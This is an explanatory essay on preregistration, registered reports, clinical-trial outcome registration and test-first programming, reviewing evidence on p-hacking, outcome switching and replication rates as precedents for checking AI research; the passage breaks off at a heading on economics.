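# Criteria fixed before results: preregistration, registered reports and test-first development as precedents for judging AI research

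## What it means to fix the criteria first, and why it should matter

Fixing the criteria first means writing down what will count as success before anyone has seen the results. Medical researchers do this when they declare in advance which measurement will decide whether a drug works. Some psychologists and economists do it in their study plans, and some programmers do it by writing tests before the code. The methods differ considerably between fields.

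In preregistration, a researcher deposits a time-stamped, read-only plan of a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis before seeing any of the data. Economists usually call the detailed analysis section a pre-analysis plan, and medicine has its own public registries for clinical trials. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists reporting every planned analysis as a key feature of preregistration, so a researcher who registers six analyses and writes up only the two that worked has not really preregistered. In *A manifesto for reproducible science*, Munafò, Nosek and colleagues (2017) estimated that more than 60% of clinical trials were preregistered, compared with fewer than 5% of other studies.

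A registered report is a journal article whose plan is peer-reviewed before the authors collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the finished article whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. This promise is called in-principle acceptance.

In test-driven development (TDD), the programming version of this practice, the programmer writes an automated test before the code. The test is a small program that checks whether the code does what it should. Kent Beck, whose 2002 book set out the method, gives the steps in his 2023 post *Canon TDD*: list the scenarios to cover, turn exactly one into a runnable test, change the code until that test and all the earlier ones pass, tidy the code if needed, and repeat.

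### What goes wrong when the criteria come last

Researchers usually test a hypothesis by calculating how often data at least as striking as theirs would turn up if there were no effect. That frequency is the p-value, and when it falls below 5% they call the result statistically significant. A significant result where no effect exists is a false positive. The 5% threshold limits the risk of a false positive to 5% when no effect exists, but only for a single test that the researcher chose without looking at the data.

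In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) introduced the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for the many defensible decisions a researcher can make after seeing the data. For example, in roughly 30 articles on reaction times from one psychology journal, most researchers threw out responses that were "too fast", but that could mean the fastest 2.5%, or anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs is wrong, so researchers can justify whichever one gives the result they want.

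*P-hacking* is using that freedom until something turns up significant and then reporting only that. For example, a researcher finds no difference between two groups, drops the slowest participants, tries again, drops the oldest as well, and publishes the third attempt. *HARKing* stands for hypothesizing after the results are known. Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined it as presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. In an example from FORRT's online glossary entry *HARKing*, a researcher finds an effect in one subgroup and then writes an introduction that "predicts" it. *Publication bias* affects whole studies. For example, ten laboratories test the same food supplement, nine find nothing and move on to other work, and the tenth finds an effect and gets its paper into a journal.

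This can all happen without dishonesty. Simmons and colleagues attributed it to ambiguity about the right decision combined with a wish for a significant result, and said that they give in to it too.

### The arithmetic of several tries

Suppose that there is no effect to find and that a researcher uses the 5% threshold. Each test then has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing. If the researcher runs *k* independent tests, the chance that all of them correctly find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of at least one false positive is

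1 − 0.95^k

When there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold is 5% for one test, 23% for 5 independent tests, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. Munafò and colleagues describe a researcher who records ten variables that could each serve as the outcome and chooses among them after seeing the results. If the ten were independent and the treatment did nothing, that researcher would still have a significant result to report 40% of the time. The calculation is the same if twenty laboratories run one test each and only the significant result reaches a journal, so p-hacking and publication bias are the same problem, whether one researcher runs all the tests or many laboratories share them.

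The formula assumes independent tries, but several analyses of the same dataset overlap, so the false-positive rate is lower than the formula gives. To find out how much lower, Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 samples for each of several scenarios, with no real effect and 20 observations per group to start with. They counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses gave a significant result.

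| What the simulated researcher may do | False positives at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes and test either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Test after 20 observations per group, then add 10 more per group and retest if nothing shows | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two or all three | 12.6% |
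| Two outcomes and extra observations | 14.4% |
| Two outcomes, extra observations and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Each liberty looks harmless alone, but a researcher who takes all four is more likely than not to find an effect that does not exist. Even with a stricter threshold of 1%, the same researcher still gets a false positive 21.5% of the time. Someone who starts with 10 observations per group, tests after every additional one and stops at significance or at 50 per group will find a nonexistent effect 22% of the time. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to using interim results to decide when to stop collecting data.

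The 60.7% figure shows what ordinary choices permit. It does not estimate how many published findings are false, because nobody knows how many researchers take all four liberties at once. But the simulation leaves out many common choices, such as excluding participants, and some fields allow far more choices than psychology. Munafò and colleagues cite a case in which a single brain-scan dataset was analysed in almost 7,000 ways, and over 90% of the brain's voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain) showed significant activation in at least one analysis.

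Simmons and colleagues also demonstrated the problem with real participants. They first reported that 20 undergraduates had listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track that came with Windows 7. According to their birth dates, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. The numbers were accurate, but a song cannot change a birth date. The researchers then disclosed what they had left out. They had tested 34 students, some of whom heard a children's song in a third condition. They had checked the results after every ten or so participants, with no rule for when to stop. They had also asked ten further questions, and the result depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.33.

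Simmons and colleagues rejected the idea of correcting the significance threshold for the number of tests, because no one can say how many choices went into a given finding, and a vague correction rule would itself add another choice. An advance plan avoids this problem by making the tests countable. In *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, Nosek, Beck and colleagues (2019) list this among the benefits of preregistration, since readers who know how many tests the researcher ran can work out the error rate for the whole set. In 2011, Simmons and colleagues mostly proposed disclosure instead. Of their six rules for authors, the one that most clearly requires a decision in advance is that authors decide when to stop collecting data before they begin.

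In test-driven development, a programmer reruns the same test until the code passes. This is acceptable because a software test does not normally have a one-in-twenty probability of passing by chance. The main concern is test gaming, where code passes without doing what the test's author wanted to check.

### How often published findings held up

A simulation cannot show how bad the published record is. For that, someone has to run the studies again.

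The best-known early attempt, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), repeated 100 studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. Each team asked the original authors for materials and comments, and publicly registered its protocol before running its study. Of the 97 original studies that had reported a significant result, 35 (36%) had a significant replication. The replications had an average statistical power of 0.92, meaning a 92% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so about 89 should have been significant if all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported. The average effect, measured as a correlation coefficient, fell from 0.403 to 0.197. The replication rate was about 50% in cognitive psychology and about 25% in social psychology.

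That project covered one discipline and one year, and is now more than a decade old. A much larger one, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It tested 274 claims from 164 papers that 54 journals had published between 2009 and 2018, in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. The work was part of a programme of DARPA, the US military's research funding agency. The teams preregistered their replications and put each design through peer review beforehand. They found a significant effect with the same pattern as the original for 151 of the 274 claims, or 55.1%. Some papers contributed several claims, and the figure is 49.3% if each paper counts once. For another 24 claims, they found a significant effect with the opposite pattern. The median effect, again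 as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

"About half" is a fair summary of the replication rate, but the rate depends on how one defines replication. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of success to the same data and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and new evidence, which counts the original's success toward the replication's. Some of the lowest come from measures that count a replication as a failure if its effect is clearly larger or smaller than the original's. A team that chose its measure after seeing the data could therefore have reported either a crisis or a reasonably healthy literature.

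Some of the shortfall has innocent causes. The project replicated only positive results, which on average owe a little to luck, so some decline was bound to happen. How much is hard to say, but the selection cannot have removed many claims, because 89.6% of all claims in a subsample of 200 papers were significant. A replication can also miss a real effect by chance, or differ from the original in a way that nobody thought important. Tyner and colleagues caution that one failed replication does not refute the original claim.

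Neither project shows that flexible analysis caused the failures. Other possible causes include small samples, poor measures and unpublished null results, meaning studies that did not show the effect they looked for. Nor does either project directly compare studies that had advance plans with studies that did not. The 2026 replications also had far larger samples than the originals (a median of 545 against 206, where the comparison was possible), so their smaller and probably more accurate effects cannot be attributed to advance plans alone. A replication can also succeed and still mislead if it repeats a faulty measure from the original, because fixing a criterion in advance does not make it a good one.

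### Three things an advance criterion can do

People who recommend writing the criteria first often run together three benefits that are worth keeping apart.

One reason to fix the criteria first is to limit the author's choices. A researcher who has already named the outcome, the sample size and the rule for exclusions has fewer ways to reach significance at the 5% level by trying different analyses. Munafò and colleagues call preregistration a form of blinding, since data that do not exist yet cannot influence the researcher's decisions. In principle, a private plan that could not be altered would do this as well as a public one. How much a plan limits choices depends on how precise it is. "We will exclude outliers" still lets the researcher choose any reaction-time cut-off. Nosek and colleagues say the need for precision makes preregistration hard, and that researchers doing it for the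 first time can be jarred to find how many of their earlier decisions had depended on the data. Not everyone accepts that the timing of a decision matters to the statistics at all. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that preregistration cannot ensure rigour and may lock researchers into a faulty plan, a point debated in both psychology and economics.

Fixing criteria in advance can also let outsiders see what the author changed, provided there is a dated public copy and someone compares it with the finished article. The author does not have to follow the plan. Nosek and colleagues advise researchers to depart from it when that improves the study, and to report each deviation, if possible next to the result that the original plan would have given. *Reducing bias, increasing transparency and calibrating confidence with preregistration* treats this transparency as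 a separate function from reducing bias, one that lets readers judge the risk of bias and adjust their confidence. If nobody opens the registry, this benefit is lost, though the plan may still have helped the author stay disciplined.

The remaining benefit is getting null results published. A registry helps a little, because a study that never appears in a journal still leaves an entry that others can find, but that entry is no substitute for an article with results. Disclosure rules do not help either, as Simmons and colleagues conceded about their own. Registered reports address the problem directly, because reviewers and editors make their decision before there are any results. Cambridge University Press, in *Registered Reports*, gives reducing publication bias as the purpose of the format.

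A practice can deliver one of these benefits without the others. Writing the test first limits a programmer's freedom to declare the code finished, but the programmer can usually edit the test, and test-first development has no obvious counterpart to a null result. A trial registry makes changes visible but may still leave an author quite free to make them.

AI systems make all of this more pressing. An AI research agent, meaning a system that plans, runs and writes up studies with little human help, can run a hundred analyses for the price of some computing time. If those analyses are independent, the formula above gives a 99.4% chance of at least one false positive. Munafò and colleagues had already observed in 2017, writing about ordinary software, that people over-interpret noise more easily when analysis is rapid, flexible and automated. An expert still needs hours or days to check a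 paper or a large piece of code properly, so output can grow much faster than checking. A criterion written down beforehand might save some of that expert time, since comparing a result with a stated target is quicker than reconstructing every choice behind it. Whether it does depends on who wrote the criterion and whether the system that did the work could change it.

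## Clinical trials: registering the primary outcome

In medicine, stating the criterion in advance is partly a legal duty. A clinical trial tests a treatment on people. Randomised trials assign people by chance to the treatment or to a comparison, which may be a placebo (a dummy treatment) or ordinary care. Investigators usually measure many things. A trial of a heart drug might record deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure, each at several dates. The primary outcome is the measurement they declare decisive in advance, and the others are secondary outcomes. Outcome switching means reporting a different outcome from the declared one without saying so.

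### How registration became a requirement

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, opened in 2000 under a 1997 law on treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors later ruled that its member journals would publish a trial that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling anyone. Trials that began earlier had to be registered by 13 September 2005. Registration then rose massively and became the norm, according to *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016). Even so, of the 133 trials in the paper's sample that started after the deadline, only 69 (52%) were registered on time and 22 were never registered.

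Congress followed in 2007 with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. Under this act and a 2016 rule, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, whoever is responsible for a covered trial must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The registration deadline is looser than the journals' policy, since a sponsor can enrol patients for three weeks before registering. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that the site listed more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, most of them outside the act. Exempt studies include observational studies, trials of behavioural treatments and phase 1 drug trials, the earliest tests in people.

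An entry must give the study's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, locations, recruitment status, and primary and secondary outcomes. Investigators can edit it later, but the site keeps the old versions, so anyone can look up what the entry listed before the trial began.

A registered outcome works as a criterion only if it specifies what will be measured and when. Investigators who register only "depression" can still choose any questionnaire and any date, which they cannot do if they register "score on this questionnaire 12 weeks after the first dose". Viergever, Karam and colleagues (2014), in *The Quality of Registration of Clinical Trials*, examined a random sample of 386 entries from 2012, taken from registries around the world. Only 57.6% of the primary outcomes met that standard, up from 38.2% in 2008–09. In 48% of the entries, the trial was registered in a later month than its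 first enrolment, typically eight months later.

### Fewer successes after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) provide evidence on registration in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They looked for every large trial of a drug or dietary supplement against cardiovascular disease that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government funder, had supported between 1970 and 2012. They counted a trial as large if its direct costs were above $500,000 a year. They found 55 such trials and recalculated the results in a uniform way.

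Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. One trial in each group showed significant harm, and the rest were null. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant positive effect on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the investigators in those trials had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the 25 (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate. The range depends on whether the 12 include the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome.

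This shows what the later investigators could have done, but readers cannot check whether the earlier ones did it, because their trials had no dated registry entries to compare with the papers. Still, 7 of the 30 papers named no primary outcome, which suggests that some may have. Some of the 12 secondary effects may also be real, because a drug can lower blood pressure and still fail to prevent deaths.

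### Whether registration caused the drop

Kaplan and Irvin compared earlier trials with later ones. None of the earlier trials were registered and all of the later ones were, so their data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000.

Their table also gives the year in which each trial's funding began, and for 18 of the 25 later trials that year is before 2000. Those investigators cannot have registered before they started, because ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist. Two of the 25 trials were in print by the end of 2000, at most months after the site opened. Registering late cannot have influenced how a trial was designed, though it can still stop investigators from switching outcomes when they write up, provided they have not yet seen the results.

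Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations and rejected most of them:

- Newer trials might have compared drugs with effective alternatives, which are harder to beat than a placebo. But 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.
- Industry influence might have declined. But 23 of the 25 later trials had industry money or donated drugs, and industry influence should produce more positive results.
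- Better trial management might have made the estimates more precise. That should have made real benefits easier to detect.
- Journals might have stopped ignoring null results. But 88% of the large trials in their search reached publication, and they cite an earlier NHLBI analysis that put the figure at 97%, which leaves few null trials to have gone missing.
- The supply of good new drugs might have dried up. But nearly all of the trials tested treatments that other researchers had already studied.

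The reply about the supply of drugs is weaker than the others, because there may be little left to show about a treatment that other researchers have already studied. Kaplan and Irvin also concede that ordinary heart care has improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and that the NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. They say they cannot call the link with registration causal.

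Their tables also show a change in the type of primary outcome. By a rough count, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used an intermediate measure, such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, but only 4 of the 25 later ones did. The rest counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, which are harder to influence. This change cannot explain the whole drop in the success rate, because the rate also fell among the trials that counted events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

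A better test compares registered and unregistered trials of the same treatments. Dechartres and colleagues did this using meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials of one treatment. Trials registered late or never tended to show larger benefits than those registered on time. The ratio of the two groups' results was 0.81, where 1 means no difference and lower values mean larger benefits in the trials not registered on time. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, so there may be no difference.

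Studies of particular fields disagree about whether registered trials report favourable results less often. In the journals of medical specialty societies, *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). For acupuncture, *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* found almost identical rates of significant results, 55.9% without registration and 52.7% with it. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009) compared trials of new cancer drugs and, according to Dechartres and colleagues, found no difference in how often the conclusions favoured the drug. Dechartres and colleagues also cite a cardiology study in which registered trials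 were less often positive.

These comparisons are also flawed because investigators who skip registration may differ from the rest in other ways. In the Dechartres sample, the median unregistered trial had 87 participants, compared with 242 for trials registered on time, and unregistered trials more often had weak or unclear safeguards against bias in assigning patients to groups. Small or badly run trials often show larger effects whether or not they are registered. Registration probably reduces the share of positive results somewhat, but nothing in the later studies suggests an effect as large as a fall from 57% to 8%.

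### Checking papers against plans

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at Oxford compared the finished paper with the advance plan for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. CONSORT allows investigators to change an outcome after the trial starts if they declare the change in the paper and give reasons.

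For each of the 67 trials, one researcher looked for a protocol (the full study plan) dated before the trial began or, if there was none, a registry entry. The researcher then searched the paper for every outcome in the plan. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior member of the team repeated it. If the authors had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported. The team sent the journal a short correction letter whenever it found an undeclared discrepancy.

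The 67 plans contained 97 primary outcomes, and the papers reported 76% of them correctly. They reported only 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also included 365 new outcomes without saying they were new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
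|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |

One undeclared change to a minor secondary outcome was enough to trigger a letter, and the team did not judge whether any discrepancy altered a trial's conclusions. The 76% figure is therefore a better guide than the 87% figure to how often papers departed from the declared criterion. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had by far the best record on primary outcomes, and pre-trial protocols were available for 19 of its 22 trials, but it rejected every letter.

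Checking each trial took between 1 and 7 hours, so the whole sample, which covered six weeks of trials from five journals, took between 67 and 469 hours. Goldacre and colleagues posted all their coding online for authors and editors to contest, and learned of only two errors among 756 discrepancies. They also fixed their own outcomes in advance and disclosed in the paper that they had added two more at the end.

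### How editors and trialists replied

Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry and the protocol, which is true in principle, though few readers will spend hours doing so. They also said they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. Both they and the editors of *JAMA* argued that there was no space to report every planned outcome, although the papers included hundreds of unplanned ones. *JAMA* added that errors in the registry were mainly a matter for the people who run the registries. *The Lancet* published most of the letters, on average 150 days after receiving them, and left the trialists to reply.

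The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* defended flexibility, writing that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor ones and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". CONSORT already allows outcomes to change, since it asks only that changes be disclosed. The editors also complained that registry entries are often vague or out of date. This objection is stronger, because many of the entries that Viergever and colleagues examined were too loose to check, but a vague entry is a fault in the plan itself.

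A companion paper by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), also titled *COMPare*, examines the trialists' replies. Twenty teams answered the 23 published letters, and nearly every answer contained a statement that Goldacre and colleagues considered inaccurate or problematic. This finding calls for some caution because they were judging replies to their own criticism. Some trialists stressed how hard trials are to run, or said they had not meant to manipulate anything. Others relied on a protocol that the public could not see.

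Some of the objections are worth considering. One team, which had compared drugs for resistant high blood pressure, said it had fixed its analysis before unblinding the data, when no one could yet see which patients had received which drug. People who cannot see the results by group cannot easily choose an outcome to suit them, so changing the outcome may have done no harm. Readers still need to know about the change, and Goldacre and colleagues found conflicting sets of outcomes for this trial in documents from February, June and July 2015. Another team objected to counting each follow-up date as a separate outcome, which had given its trial 21 unplanned outcomes. CONSORT does treat each date separately, with good reason, because researchers who can choose the date can choose among results. But counting this way can make a modest lapse look large.

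### How common outcome switching is now

Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 systematic review of 27 studies in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy between the planned and published primary outcome. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a 2024 analysis of journals on digestive and liver disease, found at least one major discrepancy in 76 of 285 registered trials (26.7%). In 32 of those trials the researchers had changed the time of measurement, in 21 they had left out a registered primary outcome, and in 13 they had promoted a secondary outcome to primary.

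The rate for malaria trials is no better. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* covers 466 journal papers. In 26.6% of them, the primary outcomes did not match the registry entry at all, and in another 21% they matched only in part. Only four papers gave a specific reason for the difference. Rates vary by field and method, though. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, includes a 2017 analysis that found outcome switching in 39 of 216 cancer trials (18%).

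It is harder to establish whether switching favours positive results. Eight of the studies in the 2015 review looked at this, and in half the trials the switch favoured a significant result. The reviewers thought this was an underestimate because they could not see every outcome the investigators had measured. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues, 2015) analysed 13,238 completed trials with posted results. Trials whose registered primary outcome had changed after the trial ended had 1.53 times the odds of a significant primary outcome. But more than 12,000 of the entries had changed in this way, many perhaps only in wording, so the comparison group of unchanged entries was small and unusual.

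Editors and reviewers can also prompt additions to a trial's plan after the fact. Hopewell, Witt and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, surveyed 258 researchers who had recently published randomised trials. Editors or reviewers had asked only 8 of them to change or clarify the primary outcome, but had asked 94 (36%) for extra analyses. Most complied, and about half of the 94 said they did so to avoid rejection. In 72 of the 94 cases, the published paper did not identify the extra analyses as unplanned. Peer review also had a benefit, since nearly all requests to change a conclusion were for more caution. Fewer than a third of those invited took part in the survey, so the true rates may differ.

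### Trials that never report

Some trials never lead to a published result, and researchers cannot find the unregistered ones by searching a registry. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* instead starts from 347 randomised trials that ethics committees in the UK, Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved in 2016. Of these, 5.8% were unregistered, 31.1% stopped early, mostly because they could not recruit enough patients, and 20.5% had no results available. In the malaria study, 30% of 544 registered trials had led to no report of any kind.

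The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, reported similar numbers in an April press release. The FDA (2026) said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov, though some of those trials may have appeared in journals. In March the agency had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. In the 2016 sample, however, industry sponsors made their results available more often than other sponsors did.

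A legal duty to post results seems to help. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers one class of diabetes drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials under the US law, but for only 177 of the other 687 that had reached primary completion. Some of that gap may reflect who runs the trials under that law, since industry sponsors also post results more often.

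Enforcement has been light. The FDA can fine an offender up to $10,000 a day, but the March messages were only reminders, according to the National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026). In July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight notices of noncompliance since 2021 and no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported two more letters, sent in October to Duchesnay and Addex. These cases concern missing results, which officials can find by looking for overdue entries, whereas a trained reader needs hours to find a switched outcome.

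## Psychology and economics: publishing the study plan in advance

Psychologists and economists mostly register their study plans by choice, whereas journals and the law require clinical trial investigators to register. However, some psychology and economics journals now require a registered plan, and others award a badge for one. Researchers can file a plan in an afternoon on websites that don't review it.

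### Filing a plan

The best-known preregistration site in psychology is the Open Science Framework (OSF), run by the Center for Open Science, a US non-profit. Researchers fill in a template or upload a document, and the site keeps a dated copy that nobody can edit. Users had registered more than 50,000 studies there by 2020, according to the Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications suggest that prior failures to replicate were not due to failure to replicate well* (2020). AsPredicted, which Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn set up in 2015, uses a deliberately shorter form. Researchers answer a few questions about the hypothesis, the main measurement, the conditions, the analyses, the exclusions and the sample size, and the site turns the answers into a dated document of a page or two. Economists who run randomised trials usually register with the American Economic Association,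 which asks for basic details and makes a full pre-analysis plan optional.

Authors can keep a plan private for up to four years on OSF and indefinitely on AsPredicted. Outsiders cannot use a private plan to find studies that someone ran but never published. Public plans solve this problem only if nearly everyone files one, as Hilda Bastian explains in PLOS's *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, her account of a 2024 workshop at the Royal Society in London. Registration is close to universal in medicine, so researchers can use trial registries to measure how many trials go unreported, but nobody knows how many studies are missing in fields where registration is uncommon.

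### A vague plan and a precise one

Wicherts and colleagues (2016), quoted in Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (2026), set out a widely used standard for an ideal plan. The plan should describe every step from hypothesis to final report, leave only one way to interpret each step, and rule out any additional steps. The table applies this standard to an invented experiment on whether students study more if they first write down when and where they will study.

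| | Vague plan | Precise plan |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Planning will improve studying | Students who write a plan will log more minutes than students who write about their day |
| Sample | About 400 students | 200 students per group, assigned at random; recruitment stops at 400 |
| Outcome | Time spent studying | Minutes logged on the university's learning platform in the 14 days after the exercise |
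| Exclusions | Outliers and inattentive students | Only students who leave the course within the 14 days |
| Analysis | Compare the groups, controlling for relevant variables | Two-sided t-test on the group means, with no control variables |
| Support for the prediction | A significant difference | p below 0.05 and a higher mean in the planning group |
| Foreseeable trouble | Not mentioned | If the platform goes down for more than a day, the 14 days lengthen by the same amount |

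Suppose the vague plan leaves open three measures of study time, two periods, four common rules for outliers and the choice of whether to control for earlier grades. It then allows 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 analyses, while the precise plan allows one. The precise plan also fixes the sample size at 200 students per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. But it could still be a bad plan if students leave the platform open while they watch television, because time on the platform then wouldn't measure studying, however exactly the researchers define it.

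Even careful authors leave gaps in their registrations. Van Drimmelen and colleagues (2024), whose work Maziarz describes, observed researchers running a registered clinical trial in the Netherlands. The registration left some decisions open. The researchers made some of these without considering any alternative, so they could hardly have known to register them.

### Whether registered studies report fewer positive results

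If advance plans curb p-hacking, registered studies should report fewer positive results and smaller effects than other studies. Several teams have checked.

Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, drew 900 articles at random from 90 psychology journals and compared them with the 93 usable registered studies they could find in a psychology database. From each article they took the first result that addressed the main research question. That result was statistically significant in 79% of the unregistered studies and 64% of the registered ones. Effect sizes differed more, with a median correlation of 0.36 in the unregistered studies and 0.16 in the registered ones.

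The two groups differed in much more than registration. Almost a quarter of the unregistered studies involved clinical populations, against 1% of the registered ones. The registered studies more often compared separate groups of people, a design that tends to give smaller effects than testing the same people under different conditions. Among studies that tested the same people repeatedly, the median effect sizes were much closer, at 0.38 and 0.31, though only 26 of these studies were registered. The unregistered articles also went back to 1912, which probably matters less because Schäfer and Schwarz found no trend in effect sizes over time.

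The most serious problem is that 51 of the 93 registered studies (55%) were replications. Replications in psychology and the neighbouring sciences succeed about half the time. If the 51 replications had succeeded at that rate, and the other 42 studies as often as the unregistered ones, 63% of the registered studies would have had a positive result, close to the observed 64%. This calculation is rough because Schäfer and Schwarz do not give separate success rates for the replications, but it shows that registration may have had no effect.

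Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 registered psychology studies, each with a similar unregistered one. The registered studies had earned either a journal's preregistration badge or a $1,000 prize from the Center for Open Science. For each, they searched a list of articles that shared many of its references and picked the first unregistered one from the same year with new quantitative data. The average share of positive results was 69% in the registered studies and 68% in the unregistered ones. The average effect was a little smaller in the registered studies (0.29 against 0.36), but the difference was not statistically significant, and the medians were almost the same (0.28 and 0.30).

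Toth and colleagues (2021) compared registered studies with unregistered ones from the same articles, journal issues or years, and found a clear gap.

| Comparison | Registered studies | Unregistered studies | Positive results, registered and unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 93, including registered reports | 900 random articles | 64% and 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Including registered reports | Same article, journal issue or year | 48% and 66% |
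| Van den Akker and colleagues | 193, without registered reports | Matched by references and year | 69% and 68% |

Leaving out registered reports changes what the comparison measures. Journals publish registered reports even when the results are null, and Scheel and colleagues (2021) found positive results in only 44% of them. An ordinary registered plan does not guarantee publication, since the author may never write up a null result or an editor may reject the article. Even if advance plans had prevented p-hacking, the published studies that had them might therefore have looked as successful as the others.

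But registered reports can explain only part of the gap that Schäfer and Schwarz found, because only 16 of their 93 studies were labelled as registered reports. If those 16 had the 44% success rate, removing them would raise the figure for the rest from 64% to about 68%, which is 11 points below 79%. The mix of topics and replications probably accounts for much of the remainder. In the unregistered sample, the share of significant results ranged from 68% in educational psychology to 86% in clinical psychology, so a gap between studies not matched by topic may only reflect differences between branches of the field.

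One weakness of the matched comparison is that van den Akker and colleagues had to count results differently in the two groups. In registered studies, they looked up the result for each hypothesis in the plan. Unregistered studies have no such list, so they counted every result except obvious checks and those labelled exploratory. Many of these results were probably minor, and nobody had a reason to p-hack them. This would explain why their figure for unregistered studies, 68%, is so far below the 79% to 96% that other teams found by looking only at the main hypothesis. If main hypotheses did succeed more often in the unregistered studies than in the registered ones, this method would have hidden the difference.

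Their estimate is also imprecise. If 68% of results in unregistered studies are positive, a rough conversion of their 99% confidence interval puts the figure for registered studies between 55% and 79%. This range rules out gaps as large as those in the two earlier comparisons but not a drop of ten points. Van den Akker and colleagues also point out that researchers who choose to register may differ from those who do not, for example by being younger or more conscientious.

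They did find differences in planning. Researchers justified the sample size with a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, in 55% of the registered studies and 23% of the others. The median sample was 216 people in registered studies and 116 in the others. Toth and colleagues similarly found that 43% of registered studies had a rule for when to stop collecting data, compared with 2% of unregistered ones. Registration does not seem to hurt a study's publication prospects. Registered articles spent about as long in peer review as unregistered ones, appeared in journals with higher impact factors and received slightly more citations, although these figures exclude studies that researchers abandoned or could not publish.

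Larger samples make real effects easier to detect, so they could have raised the share of positive results in registered studies and hidden a drop in p-hacking. Van den Akker and colleagues adjusted for sample size and still found no difference in that share, though they call this a crude test.

### Economics: registration alone or a full plan

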